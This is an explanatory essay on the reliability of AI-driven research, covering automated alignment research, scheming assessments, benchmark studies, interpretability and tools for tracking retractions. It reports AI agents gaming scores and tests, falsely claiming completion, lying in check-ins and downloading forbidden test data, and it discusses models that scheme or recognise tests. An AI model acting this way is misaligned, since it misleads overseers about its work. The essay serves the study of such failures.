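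The agents caught some major errors themselves. In one project, they calculated lower bounds for optimisation problems and wrote certificates that a separate program could check. They first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 problems. Another agent then discovered that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected. The agents repaired the program, rechecked every record and withdrew the original claim. Only 188 of the bounds passed the recheck, though a new run later raised the total to 203. None of the rejected bounds turned out to be false, but the agents no longer had valid proof of them.

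Agents found every error that Gusev and Bernal Neira know of before any person looked at the work. This is encouraging, but it does not show how many errors the agents missed. Gusev and Bernal Neira acknowledge that their partial check cannot show how much of the rest is sound.

One proposal is for experts to check a random sample of the results that agents have accepted and publish the error rate. This would take much less time than a full review, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. Suppose ten of the 45 papers contain a major error. An expert who spent 30 working days checking ten papers at random would have about a 6 percent chance of missing all the faulty ones. Even if the audit showed that most of the papers were sound, someone who wanted to build on an unchecked paper would still have to check it.

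## Automated alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and to find out whether they do. Much of their work concerns scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. If AI keeps improving quickly, human researchers may not keep up, so a leading proposal is to have automated researchers do more and more of the work.

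*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) describes how alignment research might be automated. Developers start with a model that they have confirmed is not scheming. Many copies of it work with human researchers to align the next, slightly more capable model and produce an overall safety assessment. This assessment combines many pieces of evidence into a judgement of how likely the new model is to be misaligned. If the risk looks low enough, developers deploy the new model, and it helps to align and assess the one after that. People hand over more of the research at each step.

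Each assessment therefore relies on the ones before it. If developers wrongly clear the second model, they also lose much of their reason to trust the third, because the second helped to assess it.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could look convincing and still be wrong, even if no model is scheming at the start. They set aside cases where a scheming model sabotages the research, or where researchers fail to align the next model and know they have failed.

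### Errors that survive review

Developers most want to know how a very capable model would behave if it had the chance to do serious harm, but they can't safely give it that chance. They test substitutes instead, such as how honest the model is under pressure, or whether a training method works on a weaker model. Someone then has to judge how much they can infer from the results about the very capable model.

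That judgement has no clear criteria. People can make some judgements reliably without them, such as whether a photograph shows a bus. Bowkis and colleagues think judgements about alignment evidence are harder because people get them wrong systematically, so asking more reviewers may only repeat the same mistake.

Training can then leave an AI system making mainly the errors that reviewers miss. Suppose the system tends to make 90 kinds of mistake that reviewers would catch and ten that they would miss. Training that rewards work reviewers approve of discourages the 90 but not the ten. The system's papers then contain fewer errors, but review catches none of those that remain.

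Bowkis and colleagues go further and say that AI-written alignment research might contain more errors after review than human research does. The example doesn't support this, because the ten hidden kinds were there all along. The claim would follow if training also taught the system to produce persuasive wrong answers when right ones were hard to find. There is some evidence of this from impossible coding problems, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 percent of attempts. Their developers have since replaced both models, and this behavior is easy to catch because the testers know the tasks are impossible.

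AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py` and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents may later invent the measures of alignment that other agents try to improve. A flaw in such a measure would carry over into all the research that used it.

### Ten studies that agree

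Even if every study is sound, people can combine them into an overconfident assessment. Suppose we initially think a new model is as likely to be scheming as not. Researchers run ten studies. A model that isn't scheming passes them all, while a scheming model has a 50 percent chance of passing each one. The new model passes all ten.

If the studies are independent, a scheming model would pass all ten only once in 1,024 tries, so the probability that this model is scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. But suppose all ten assume that the model can't tell when it is being tested, and there is a 10 percent chance that this assumption is false. If it is false, a scheming model behaves well in every study.

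| Evidence (the model passes everything) | Chance that a scheming model would pass | Probability that this model is scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent studies | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Ten studies that share the assumption | 10.1% | 9.2% |
| 100 studies that share the assumption | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Ten that share it, plus one that doesn't need it | 5.0% | 4.8% |

The shared assumption makes the risk about 94 times as high as it seemed. Adding 90 more studies of the same kind barely reduces the risk, while adding a single study that avoids the assumption nearly halves it. None of the ten studies reported anything false, because the model did pass.

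If the chance of a shared flaw were 1 percent instead of 10, the final figure would be about 1.1 percent. The assessment therefore depends almost entirely on how likely the flaw is, which none of the ten studies measured.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers by the same AI agent that all assume one theory of how such agents behave. Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same technique. Others are hard to spot, and a new model can create them. For example, if a model learned to interfere with its own training, every study that had assumed this was impossible would fail at the same time. People could simplify the assessment by basing it on a few key papers, but if an agent picks the papers, people have to trust its choice.

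### Why correction may come too late

Science has progressed despite poor judgement. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous ether, which Mastroianni cites as an error that scientists later discarded. It harmed nobody before the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity led physicists to abandon it. An overall safety assessment that is too optimistic could be more harmful, because developers may deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the mistake, and the model may do damage that they can't undo.

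The argument made by Bowkis and colleagues depends on a later stage at which the first serious failure is both hard to see and too harmful to recover from. The failures so far have not been like this. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of misalignment incidents. Bowkis and colleagues agree that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, partly because the models often state their intentions in their written reasoning. If failures instead get worse gradually, developers will have more warnings and more chances to correct their methods. Nobody knows whether that will happen, and it seems unwise to count on the warnings.

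Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies. One is to train agents on related tasks that people can judge and hope that the skill carries over to the original task, but this is hard to check if people can't judge that task. The other is to break a hard judgement into easier ones, for example by having two AI systems debate until they reach a single point that a person can decide. Existing methods of this kind have no good way to combine the easier judgements when the errors in them are correlated.

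### Carlsmith's case for automation

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was more hopeful in an April 2025 essay. He thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary empirical science. Researchers form a hypothesis about how a model behaves, run an experiment, debate the result and test rival interpretations. People have evaluated such work fairly well in physics and biology, so he thinks they should be able to evaluate it when AI systems produce it.

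He is more worried about conceptual research, such as identifying new threats or planning an overall strategy, where people can only think and argue. People have a weaker record in this kind of work, as long-running disagreements in philosophy show. But he suspects that people can do most of the conceptual work needed to build AI researchers as good as the best human researchers. These AI researchers could then run huge numbers of experiments on how to check conceptual research, including how to use AI to help human judges.

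Carlsmith also expects companies to put a lot of effort into evaluating AI work in other fields, because they want to automate drug discovery and their own engineering. Alignment researchers could borrow those evaluation methods, though he warns that the methods may arrive too late.

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Carlsmith says a safety case is at least partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues accept that agents can already do a lot of empirical work, but think this work involves more judgement than it seems to. For example, an agent that searches for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviour to look for and how to interpret what it finds. Both sides want experiments on whether AI help improves people's judgement. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts questions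 that experts can already answer, so that researchers can score the results.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

The optimists' best evidence is an August 2026 experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. AI agents tried to reduce ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored).

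For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and described it in writing before seeing any result. Another AI model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see one another's scores and code, but not the test questions.

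The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a new method closed. Scores were averaged across benchmarks in a way that gave a method zero if any one benchmark did not improve. The best methods' scores ranged from 26 percent for sycophancy to 96 percent for reward hacking. Chen and colleagues report 82 percent for deception in the paper version of the study.

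For all ten faults, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had never tried to improve. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others, which suggests that varied tests are worth the extra effort.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test their ideas and use the scores to improve them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. An agent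 cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

Another test came closer to the plan of having one model align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training.

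### What the benchmarks validate

These results are good evidence that agents can reduce a fault once someone has defined it and built several tests for it. The tests on new benchmarks and larger models make it unlikely that the agents merely exploited quirks in the scoring.

The check that models kept their other abilities was weaker and would reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop could be chance on its own, but a drop in all ten probably means that the training made the models worse at following instructions.

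The automated audit may also miss the same problems as the agents, because one Claude model wrote the test scenarios and judged the answers, and other Claude models had designed the training and checked the code.

Chen and colleagues chose these faults because a benchmark could show whether a method worked, which avoids relying on the fallible human judgement that worries Bowkis and colleagues. But someone still has to judge whether a good score means that a more capable model is safe. Cotra notes that when companies report good results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. The agents also had no score to optimise for faults that nobody has noticed yet, which Chen and colleagues list among the main ways the approach could fail.

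The monitor detected cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the monitor may have missed other cheating.

### Arcadia Impact's runs

Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, had trouble working out what its agents had done. In each run, several Claude agents worked for many hours and submitted a hundred or more findings, which a program scored and ranked. The team sometimes copied an agent's conversation partway through and asked the copy what it was trying to achieve. Another model then rated how well the answer and the agent's behaviour fitted what the researchers wanted.

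In the first run, agents tried to teach a model some artificial concepts. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. But the check-ins showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a rival, and another had decided the scores were mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical entries in a row.

In the second run, agents had to plant a hidden behaviour that would survive further training of the model. They reached the maximum score almost at once, so they made up harder tests and found a method that worked. The team considers this its most successful run by far, even though the official score had become useless. As the run went on, the agents' descriptions of their work became so obscure that people struggled to check the work.

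The third task was to gather evidence for a blog post, with AI judges scoring the drafts. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed, because the agents kept resubmitting almost the same text to get a lucky score. When the team repeated the run, the researcher dismissed all of it as worthless, but the check-ins showed that parts of it were real research.

The researcher was too trusting in the first run and too dismissive in the repeat of the third. Check-ins helped both times, but an agent can lie in a check-in, and the team warns against relying on them too heavily. Three runs picked as illustrations can't establish how common these problems are, but they support Bowkis and colleagues' claim that a small empirical task can require a lot of judgement, because the scores alone weren't enough to identify which runs had produced useful work.

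### A safety assessment under review

Companies already publish overall safety assessments, although people still write them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misalignment on eight main claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is very unlikely. Four kinds of evidence support this claim, including experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, several of these kinds of evidence could weaken together, much as in the ten-study example.

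Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" in its August 2026 risk report, up from "very low" in the previous report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but for a different reason. They thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

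The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked its publication, but Jurkovic and colleagues say they removed nothing and changed no conclusions. The review was also critical, which makes it hard to dismiss as a favour to the company.

The review upheld the conclusion that the risk is low, but that conclusion depends partly on the models' limited capability, which will not last as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November with much more access to Anthropic's data, again supported the conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was low. It also found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. If a later model is capable enough to do serious harm, the argument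 that the risk is low will have to depend much more on the same evidence about its alignment.

### Whether single neurons mix concepts

A safety assessment can also use interpretability research, which studies how models work internally. Much of this research has assumed that single neurons are hard to understand because many of them respond to unrelated concepts. Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore stopped interpreting neurons directly and trained a second model, often a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

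*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, October 2026) argued that the field had misread its early evidence, some of which Cammarata had helped produce. One famous example was a circuit in which an image model seemed to store information about cars among unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network reads that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published example of such a circuit. The image model's confusing final layer also became almost fully readable after design changes that kept the model's size and training data the same.

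Counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. That figure comes from preliminary checks and depends on what counts as one job, and Cammarata warns against treating it as precise.

Other groups have found related results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already reported in January that neurons can give about as sparse a description of a model's workings as autoencoders do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases sampled. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts at different times.

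The critics mostly dispute how far the good news extends. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs on each word or word fragment to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, so it may be much harder to follow even if each neuron is easy to understand. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) agrees with Cammarata about neurons but expects something like superposition in the channel that carries information between layers.

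If Cammarata is right, most findings from sparse autoencoders could still hold. A feature that reliably detects deception, for example, would still detect it. But the main reason for preferring these tools to neurons would no longer hold, nor would any conclusion that assumed neurons were unreadable. Researchers would have spent several years on an indirect method when a more direct one might have worked, though better models and tools have since made neurons easier to read.

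Reading neurons has already raised doubts about one kind of safety result. "Unlearning" methods train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. Researchers often judge these methods by whether the model's score on a test of that knowledge falls. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models trained this way and found that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The low test scores were accurate, but they were not proof that the knowledge was gone.

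## Recording what depends on what, and withdrawing it

When someone exposes a false result, researchers need to find and reconsider the work that relied on it. Current tools find the papers that cite the result, but the error doesn't affect most of those papers. The tools also miss work that relied on the result indirectly, like the subsidy estimate (C) in the wheat example.

### Lists and labels

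Most of these tools draw on the same database of retractions, which the news site Retraction Watch compiles, checking each entry by hand. Crossref, a non-profit organisation with which publishers register their papers, acquired the database in September 2023 and made it free to use. The database then held about 43,000 retractions and Crossref's own records held 14,000, for a combined total of about 50,000 after allowing for overlap. Crossref agreed to pay $175,000 at the start and $120,000 a year, rising by 5 percent annually, which seems cheap for something so widely used (Crossref, 2023). Other software can now look up a paper's status through Crossref, and reference managers such as Zotero and EndNote warn users about retracted papers in their collections.

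Mistakes in shared data also spread. The research index OpenAlex misread the Retraction Watch data (Portenoy, 2024, *Retractions data update*). For about three months, it marked some 2,300 works as retracted when they had received only a correction or an expression of concern (an editor's warning of a possible problem). OpenAlex fixed its records, but the copies it released in January and February 2024 may still contain the error.

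Publishers have also labelled retracted papers inconsistently. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a voluntary American standard, recommends that they put "RETRACTED:" before the title, watermark the PDF and notify databases. The colon helps software tell a retracted paper from a dental paper about retracted teeth. Under the standard, publishers should also, "if feasible", inform the people responsible for work that relies heavily on the retracted paper, such as a meta-analysis that includes its data. Those people decide what to do.

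### Emails to authors

Authors who cited a paper years ago have little reason to check its status again, so researchers have tried writing to them. Huang and colleagues mention a trial that covered 88 systematic reviews and clinical guidelines citing retracted papers. Of the authors contacted, 44 replied and 11 took corrective action. The retracted papers were 27 clinical trials by the Japanese researchers Yoshihiro Sato and Jun Iwamoto, mostly on preventing fractures.

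The 11 appear to include one review that a journal had retracted and one guideline that its publisher had updated before any emails went out. That leaves nine that were acted on in the following year. The researchers who ran the trial thought the findings of 45 of the 88 articles would probably change without the retracted trials. They emailed authors about 44 of these, and no public action followed for 39.

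Some authors replied that their review was too old to be worth correcting, although other researchers were still citing most of those reviews. Others lacked the resources to redo the analysis. Emailing up to three authors instead of one raised the reply rate from 40 to 63 percent, but there was no sign that it produced more corrections. Every group received an email, so the trial can't show how many authors would have acted without one.

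DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre tested alerts on a much larger scale, and with a control group, in *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article and Future Citations*. They randomly split 15,921 retracted papers in half. For one half, a program called RetractoBot emailed researchers who had cited the papers, and 246,749 emails were deliverable. Over a year of follow-up, the two halves gained new citations at almost the same rate.

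Of the 15,667 people who answered a question in the email, 80.6 percent had not known about the retractions, but telling authors about them did not measurably reduce citations. One reason may be that RetractoBot emailed only people who had already cited a paper, while new citations can come from anyone. DeVito and colleagues also did not measure whether authors corrected their existing papers, which matters more if a finding relied on the retracted one.

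### Repairs on Wikipedia

Problematic citations of retracted papers often last for years even on Wikipedia, where an editor can remove one without asking a journal or admitting a mistake. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* examined 1,181 citations. Editors added 51.5 percent of them before the retraction and 20.1 percent after it without mentioning it. The other 28.4 percent mentioned the retraction from the start.

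The time Wikipedia editors took to deal with citations to retracted papers varied a lot by subject. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* gives medians of 228 days in the physical sciences, 1,846 in the health sciences and 2,720 in the life sciences. Editors also took longer to deal with highly cited papers, perhaps because they trusted those papers more.

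A program called RetractionBot compares Wikipedia's references with the Retraction Watch database and flags the matches. One study found that editors corrected flagged citations faster than unflagged ones, which suggests that an alert works better when it reaches someone who can fix the problem immediately. But the flags were not assigned at random, so other differences between the citations may explain part of the difference in speed. The study also counted a citation as corrected only if an editor removed it or added a warning to the main text, so readers who checked the reference list may have seen the bot's warning much earlier.

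### Flags that ignore reliance

Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, built the *‘Feet of Clay’ Detector*, which searches for papers with retracted references. Its page warns that a paper may be unreliable if it cites even one retracted, removed or withdrawn work. By February 2026, Cabanac and other volunteers had found 1.12 million papers that cited at least one of about 12,000 such works, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Retract papers based on flawed citations,’ urges integrity tsar* (2026). Spending ten minutes on each paper to check whether its findings relied on the retracted work would take one person more than 90 years of full-time work.

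The tool is most useful for extreme cases. Springer Nature retracted a book chapter on lung cancer two months after publication because 64 of the studies it cited had been retracted or carried an expression of concern. In the notice, the publisher said that the statements these references supported were no longer reliable. The authors disagreed with the decision, but it is hard to see how a chapter that summarises other research could still be reliable without so many of its sources. The same flag means very little for a paper with one retracted reference in its introduction.

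Cochrane has a more precise system for its medical reviews. It flags a review only if a retracted study contributed results to the review's conclusions, and ignores retracted studies that the reviewers excluded or mentioned only as background. Retraction Watch's *New system for flagging retracted papers finds scores of them in Cochrane* reports that just under 1 percent of Cochrane's 9,500 reviews were affected. That is fewer than 95 reviews, few enough for people to check.

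Cochrane puts a note on a flagged review without waiting for its authors, then asks them to work out what the retraction changes. It used two reviews to develop this system. One, on fertility treatment for women with polycystic ovary syndrome, included four studies that had since been retracted, but removing them did not change the overall findings. The other, on antioxidants and fertility, included seven retracted studies and two with expressions of concern, and its authors will drop all nine from the analyses.

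The system works because a systematic review has to list the studies it analysed, but most papers contain no such list. The system also misses studies that are untrustworthy but not retracted, such as the seven trials by Joachim Boldt that reviewers of hydroxyethyl starch excluded on their own judgement.

Huang and colleagues want tools to track indirect citations as well. C in the wheat example is a good reason to do this, though their measure of harm is a poor one. But a tool that used only citations would soon produce too many alerts to manage. The retracted SIRT2 paper had more than 1,500 indirect citers within about two years. To follow the chain that far, a tool would need a record of which papers relied on the work they cited.

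### Truth maintenance systems

In 1979 Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, which withdraws a belief together with whatever depends on it. It was designed for programs that reason from assumptions they may later have to give up. The system stores each belief with its justifications, each of which is a set of other beliefs that are jointly enough to support the belief. A belief with two justifications can lose either one and still be held.

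Suppose the wheat example gains two more results, G and H, and the survey that supports E gets its own letter, S.

| Result | Justifications |
|---|---|
| A. Spraying cuts rust by 40 percent | Accepted directly, from a field trial |
| S. The bacterium is present on other farms after winter | Accepted directly, from a survey |
| B. Farmers earn back the cost | A |
| C. A subsidy would pay for itself | B |
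| E. The bacterium survives winter in the soil | A's soil samples, or S |
| G. A quick leaf test measures rust accurately | A, whose rust counts were used to calibrate it, or H, where it gave a believable answer |
| H. Spraying also cuts rust on barley | G, because the team measured rust with the leaf test |

G and H form a cycle, since each is a reason to believe the other. Now a journal retracts A because its data were made up. A simple version of the procedure has three steps.

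1. Withdraw A, and set aside everything that the arrows from A lead to. That means B, E and G, then C (through B) and H (through G). S stays.
2. Look for a justification that consists entirely of results still accepted. E has one, S, so the system restores E. B needs A, and C needs B. G needs A or H, and H needs G, so none of these four can return.
3. Repeat the search, in case restoring E has rescued something else. Nothing relies on E, so the system stops.

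The system withdraws B, C, G and H and keeps E. It handles the cycle between G and H correctly because it sets everything aside before it restores anything. A program that removed a result only when its last support disappeared would keep G because of H and H because of G, even though no evidence for either remains.

The system keeps the withdrawn results and their justifications, and marks the results as unsupported. If retracting A turned out to be a mistake, the system could restore all four.

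Johan de Kleer published a version in 1986 that does most of the computation before anyone withdraws an assumption. It labels each result with the smallest sets of starting assumptions that would support it. B, C, G and H each have the label {A}, and E has {A} and {S}. To withdraw A, the system ignores every set that contains A. The labels also show how much depends on A before anyone doubts it. But the labels can get very long. If a conclusion needs ten results, each with two independent supports, its label can contain 2¹⁰, or 1,024, sets.

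Both versions work only if the record is complete. If the field trial and the survey identified the bacterium with the same DNA test, that test belongs in both of E's justifications. If nobody recorded it, the system would keep E even after the test proved faulty.

### Attempts to record support

Proof libraries such as Lean's Mathlib record dependencies automatically, but in most sciences somebody has to write them down. Since about 2010, some researchers have published nanopublications, each containing a single statement, such as that a gene is linked to a disease, and its source in a form that computers can read. Micropublications add the evidence and arguments for a claim. PROV, which the web standards body W3C issued in 2013, is a standard for recording which data, people and processing steps produced a file. With such a record, a laboratory could find every graph it had made from a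 faulty dataset, but someone would still have to judge whether a paper's conclusion needed the graph.

Ma thinks earlier formats made little progress because authors did the extra work and got nothing in return. Ma proposes a "blueprint", a graph that accompanies a paper. Its nodes include claims, evidence and assumptions, and its arrows can show that one supports or contradicts another. A researcher can edit the graph in a browser while an AI agent edits the same file. Reviewers can attach an objection to a particular claim, and the software warns about problems such as a claim marked "supported" that nothing in the graph supports.

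Blueprints can also show that a conclusion needs several premises together, which a list of references cannot. Ma's own argument that AI has weakened science's filters, for example, needs three: writing a plausible paper used to be hard, it is now easy, and checking one has not become easier to the same extent. A blueprint connects all three to a single point, which then supports the conclusion, much like a justification in Doyle's system. Separate arrows from each premise to the conclusion would wrongly imply that any one premise was enough.

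It is not yet known whether blueprints save reviewers any time. Ma has built a prototype and calls the benefit a hypothesis that needs testing. A careless author could hide the hardest part of an argument inside one vague point, and a dishonest one could have AI generate a convincing graph for a fabricated study. Ma replies that a reviewer could at least check each link separately, which would make some inconsistencies easier to find.

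### A test of recorded provenance

There is some evidence that detailed records help people find errors. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents carry out research while a scientist chooses the hypotheses. The system saves each query, its result and the state of the code at that point. Separate AI agents, called audit agents, can then search the record.

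In one experiment, the researchers took 50 claims from a finished project on classifying stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They repeated this with five different selections. An AI auditor then tried to find the altered claims. Its F1 score, which reaches 1 only if the auditor flags every altered claim and no others, was 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the auditor without the record must have missed most of the altered claims.

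A record was not enough if it was badly organised. For comparison, auditors also examined the records of two other AI systems and did worse. Someone had deleted from one system's report a warning about using the same data to choose and evaluate a model. All three auditors missed the deletion because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

The researchers created these errors by making the report disagree with the record, and errors of that kind are the easiest to find with a record. If the original data had been wrong, the report and the record would still have agreed. Queen and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not measure whether the science is correct. They were also testing their own system.

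A second experiment gave eight people an hour to find errors planted in a paper. Four had the paper and its code, and found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. The other four also had the record and an AI audit agent, and found an average of 3.5. The groups were tiny, and the experiment can't separate the benefit of the record from that of the agent. The second group reported 33 problems, of which 14 matched a planted error. The other 19 may have included both real flaws and false alarms.

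The record also helped with a real error. In a project on proteins, an agent had downloaded the test data despite instructions not to. An audit agent traced the download to a particular round. The team went back to the end of round 5, blocked the download and ran the later rounds again. This removed everything that could have relied on the leaked data, but also any later work that hadn't, which a truth maintenance system would have kept. That waste may not matter much for research that a computer can repeat, but it would for a five-year clinical trial.

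### Cost, incentives and false alarms

In practice, software would have to label the links in millions of existing papers. Suppose one in ten citing papers relies on the paper it cites, and a program classifies 90 percent of papers of each kind correctly. Among 1,000 papers that cite a retracted paper, it would find 90 of the 100 that rely on it and wrongly flag 90 of the other 900. Half the flags would be false, but people would have 180 papers to check instead of 1,000. The program would do worse on longer chains, recognising all the links in a three-step chain only 73 percent of the time.

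For new papers, it would take less work to ask authors to mark the few references their main findings depend on. They know best which ones these are, and marking them would take minutes. But they have a reason to mark too few, since their own paper would come into doubt if any marked reference later proved wrong.

Cabanac told Times Higher Education that researchers are reluctant to retract papers that cite fraudulent work. They say they cited it in good faith, and they fear that others will assume they did something wrong. Samsonau (2026), in *Visible, Trackable, Forkable*, blames this reluctance on the fact that the only milder option is a brief correction, which later readers may overlook. When programmers fix a bug, the project's history shows both the bug and the fix. Samsonau would like research to have a similar public history, which anyone could copy and continue from the point where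 they disagree.

The comparison with software is helpful but has limits. People who use a program run it again and notice if an update breaks something, but researchers who have finished a paper may never look at the analysis again, and a public history would not by itself give them a reason to. Cochrane's notes may be a better model, because a note can record that someone checked the review and found no change. Such a note carries no stigma, and it saves the next reader from wondering whether anyone has checked.

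### Support that comes in degrees

A truth maintenance system either accepts a belief or doesn't, but most scientific evidence only makes a claim more or less likely. Suppose we start with even odds on a claim, and three independent studies each multiply the odds by three. The claim is then about 96 percent likely. If journals retract the studies one at a time, the probability falls to 90 percent, then 75, then 50. A system that treated each study as a sufficient justification would keep accepting the claim until the third retraction.

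Researchers could store probabilities instead, but for most claims nobody knows what numbers to use. Meta-analyses are an exception. They already contain the weights, so a computer could recalculate one as soon as a journal retracted a trial in it. For other results, it may be enough to add a third label, "needs rechecking", between "stands" and "withdrawn".

### Results inside AI models

Unlike a truth maintenance system, an AI model keeps no record of which papers led it to a claim, because training only adjusts billions of numbers. To withdraw a retracted result, a developer would have to retrain the model without the paper or any review that repeated its claim, which would be very expensive. Unlearning methods are a doubtful substitute, since many seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

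Keeping the record outside the model is easier. An AI system can check Crossref's data before it uses a paper, and clear labels helped the larger models in Gracia's test. This works only for claims the system looks up, because when the model states a retracted finding from memory, there may be no reference to check.
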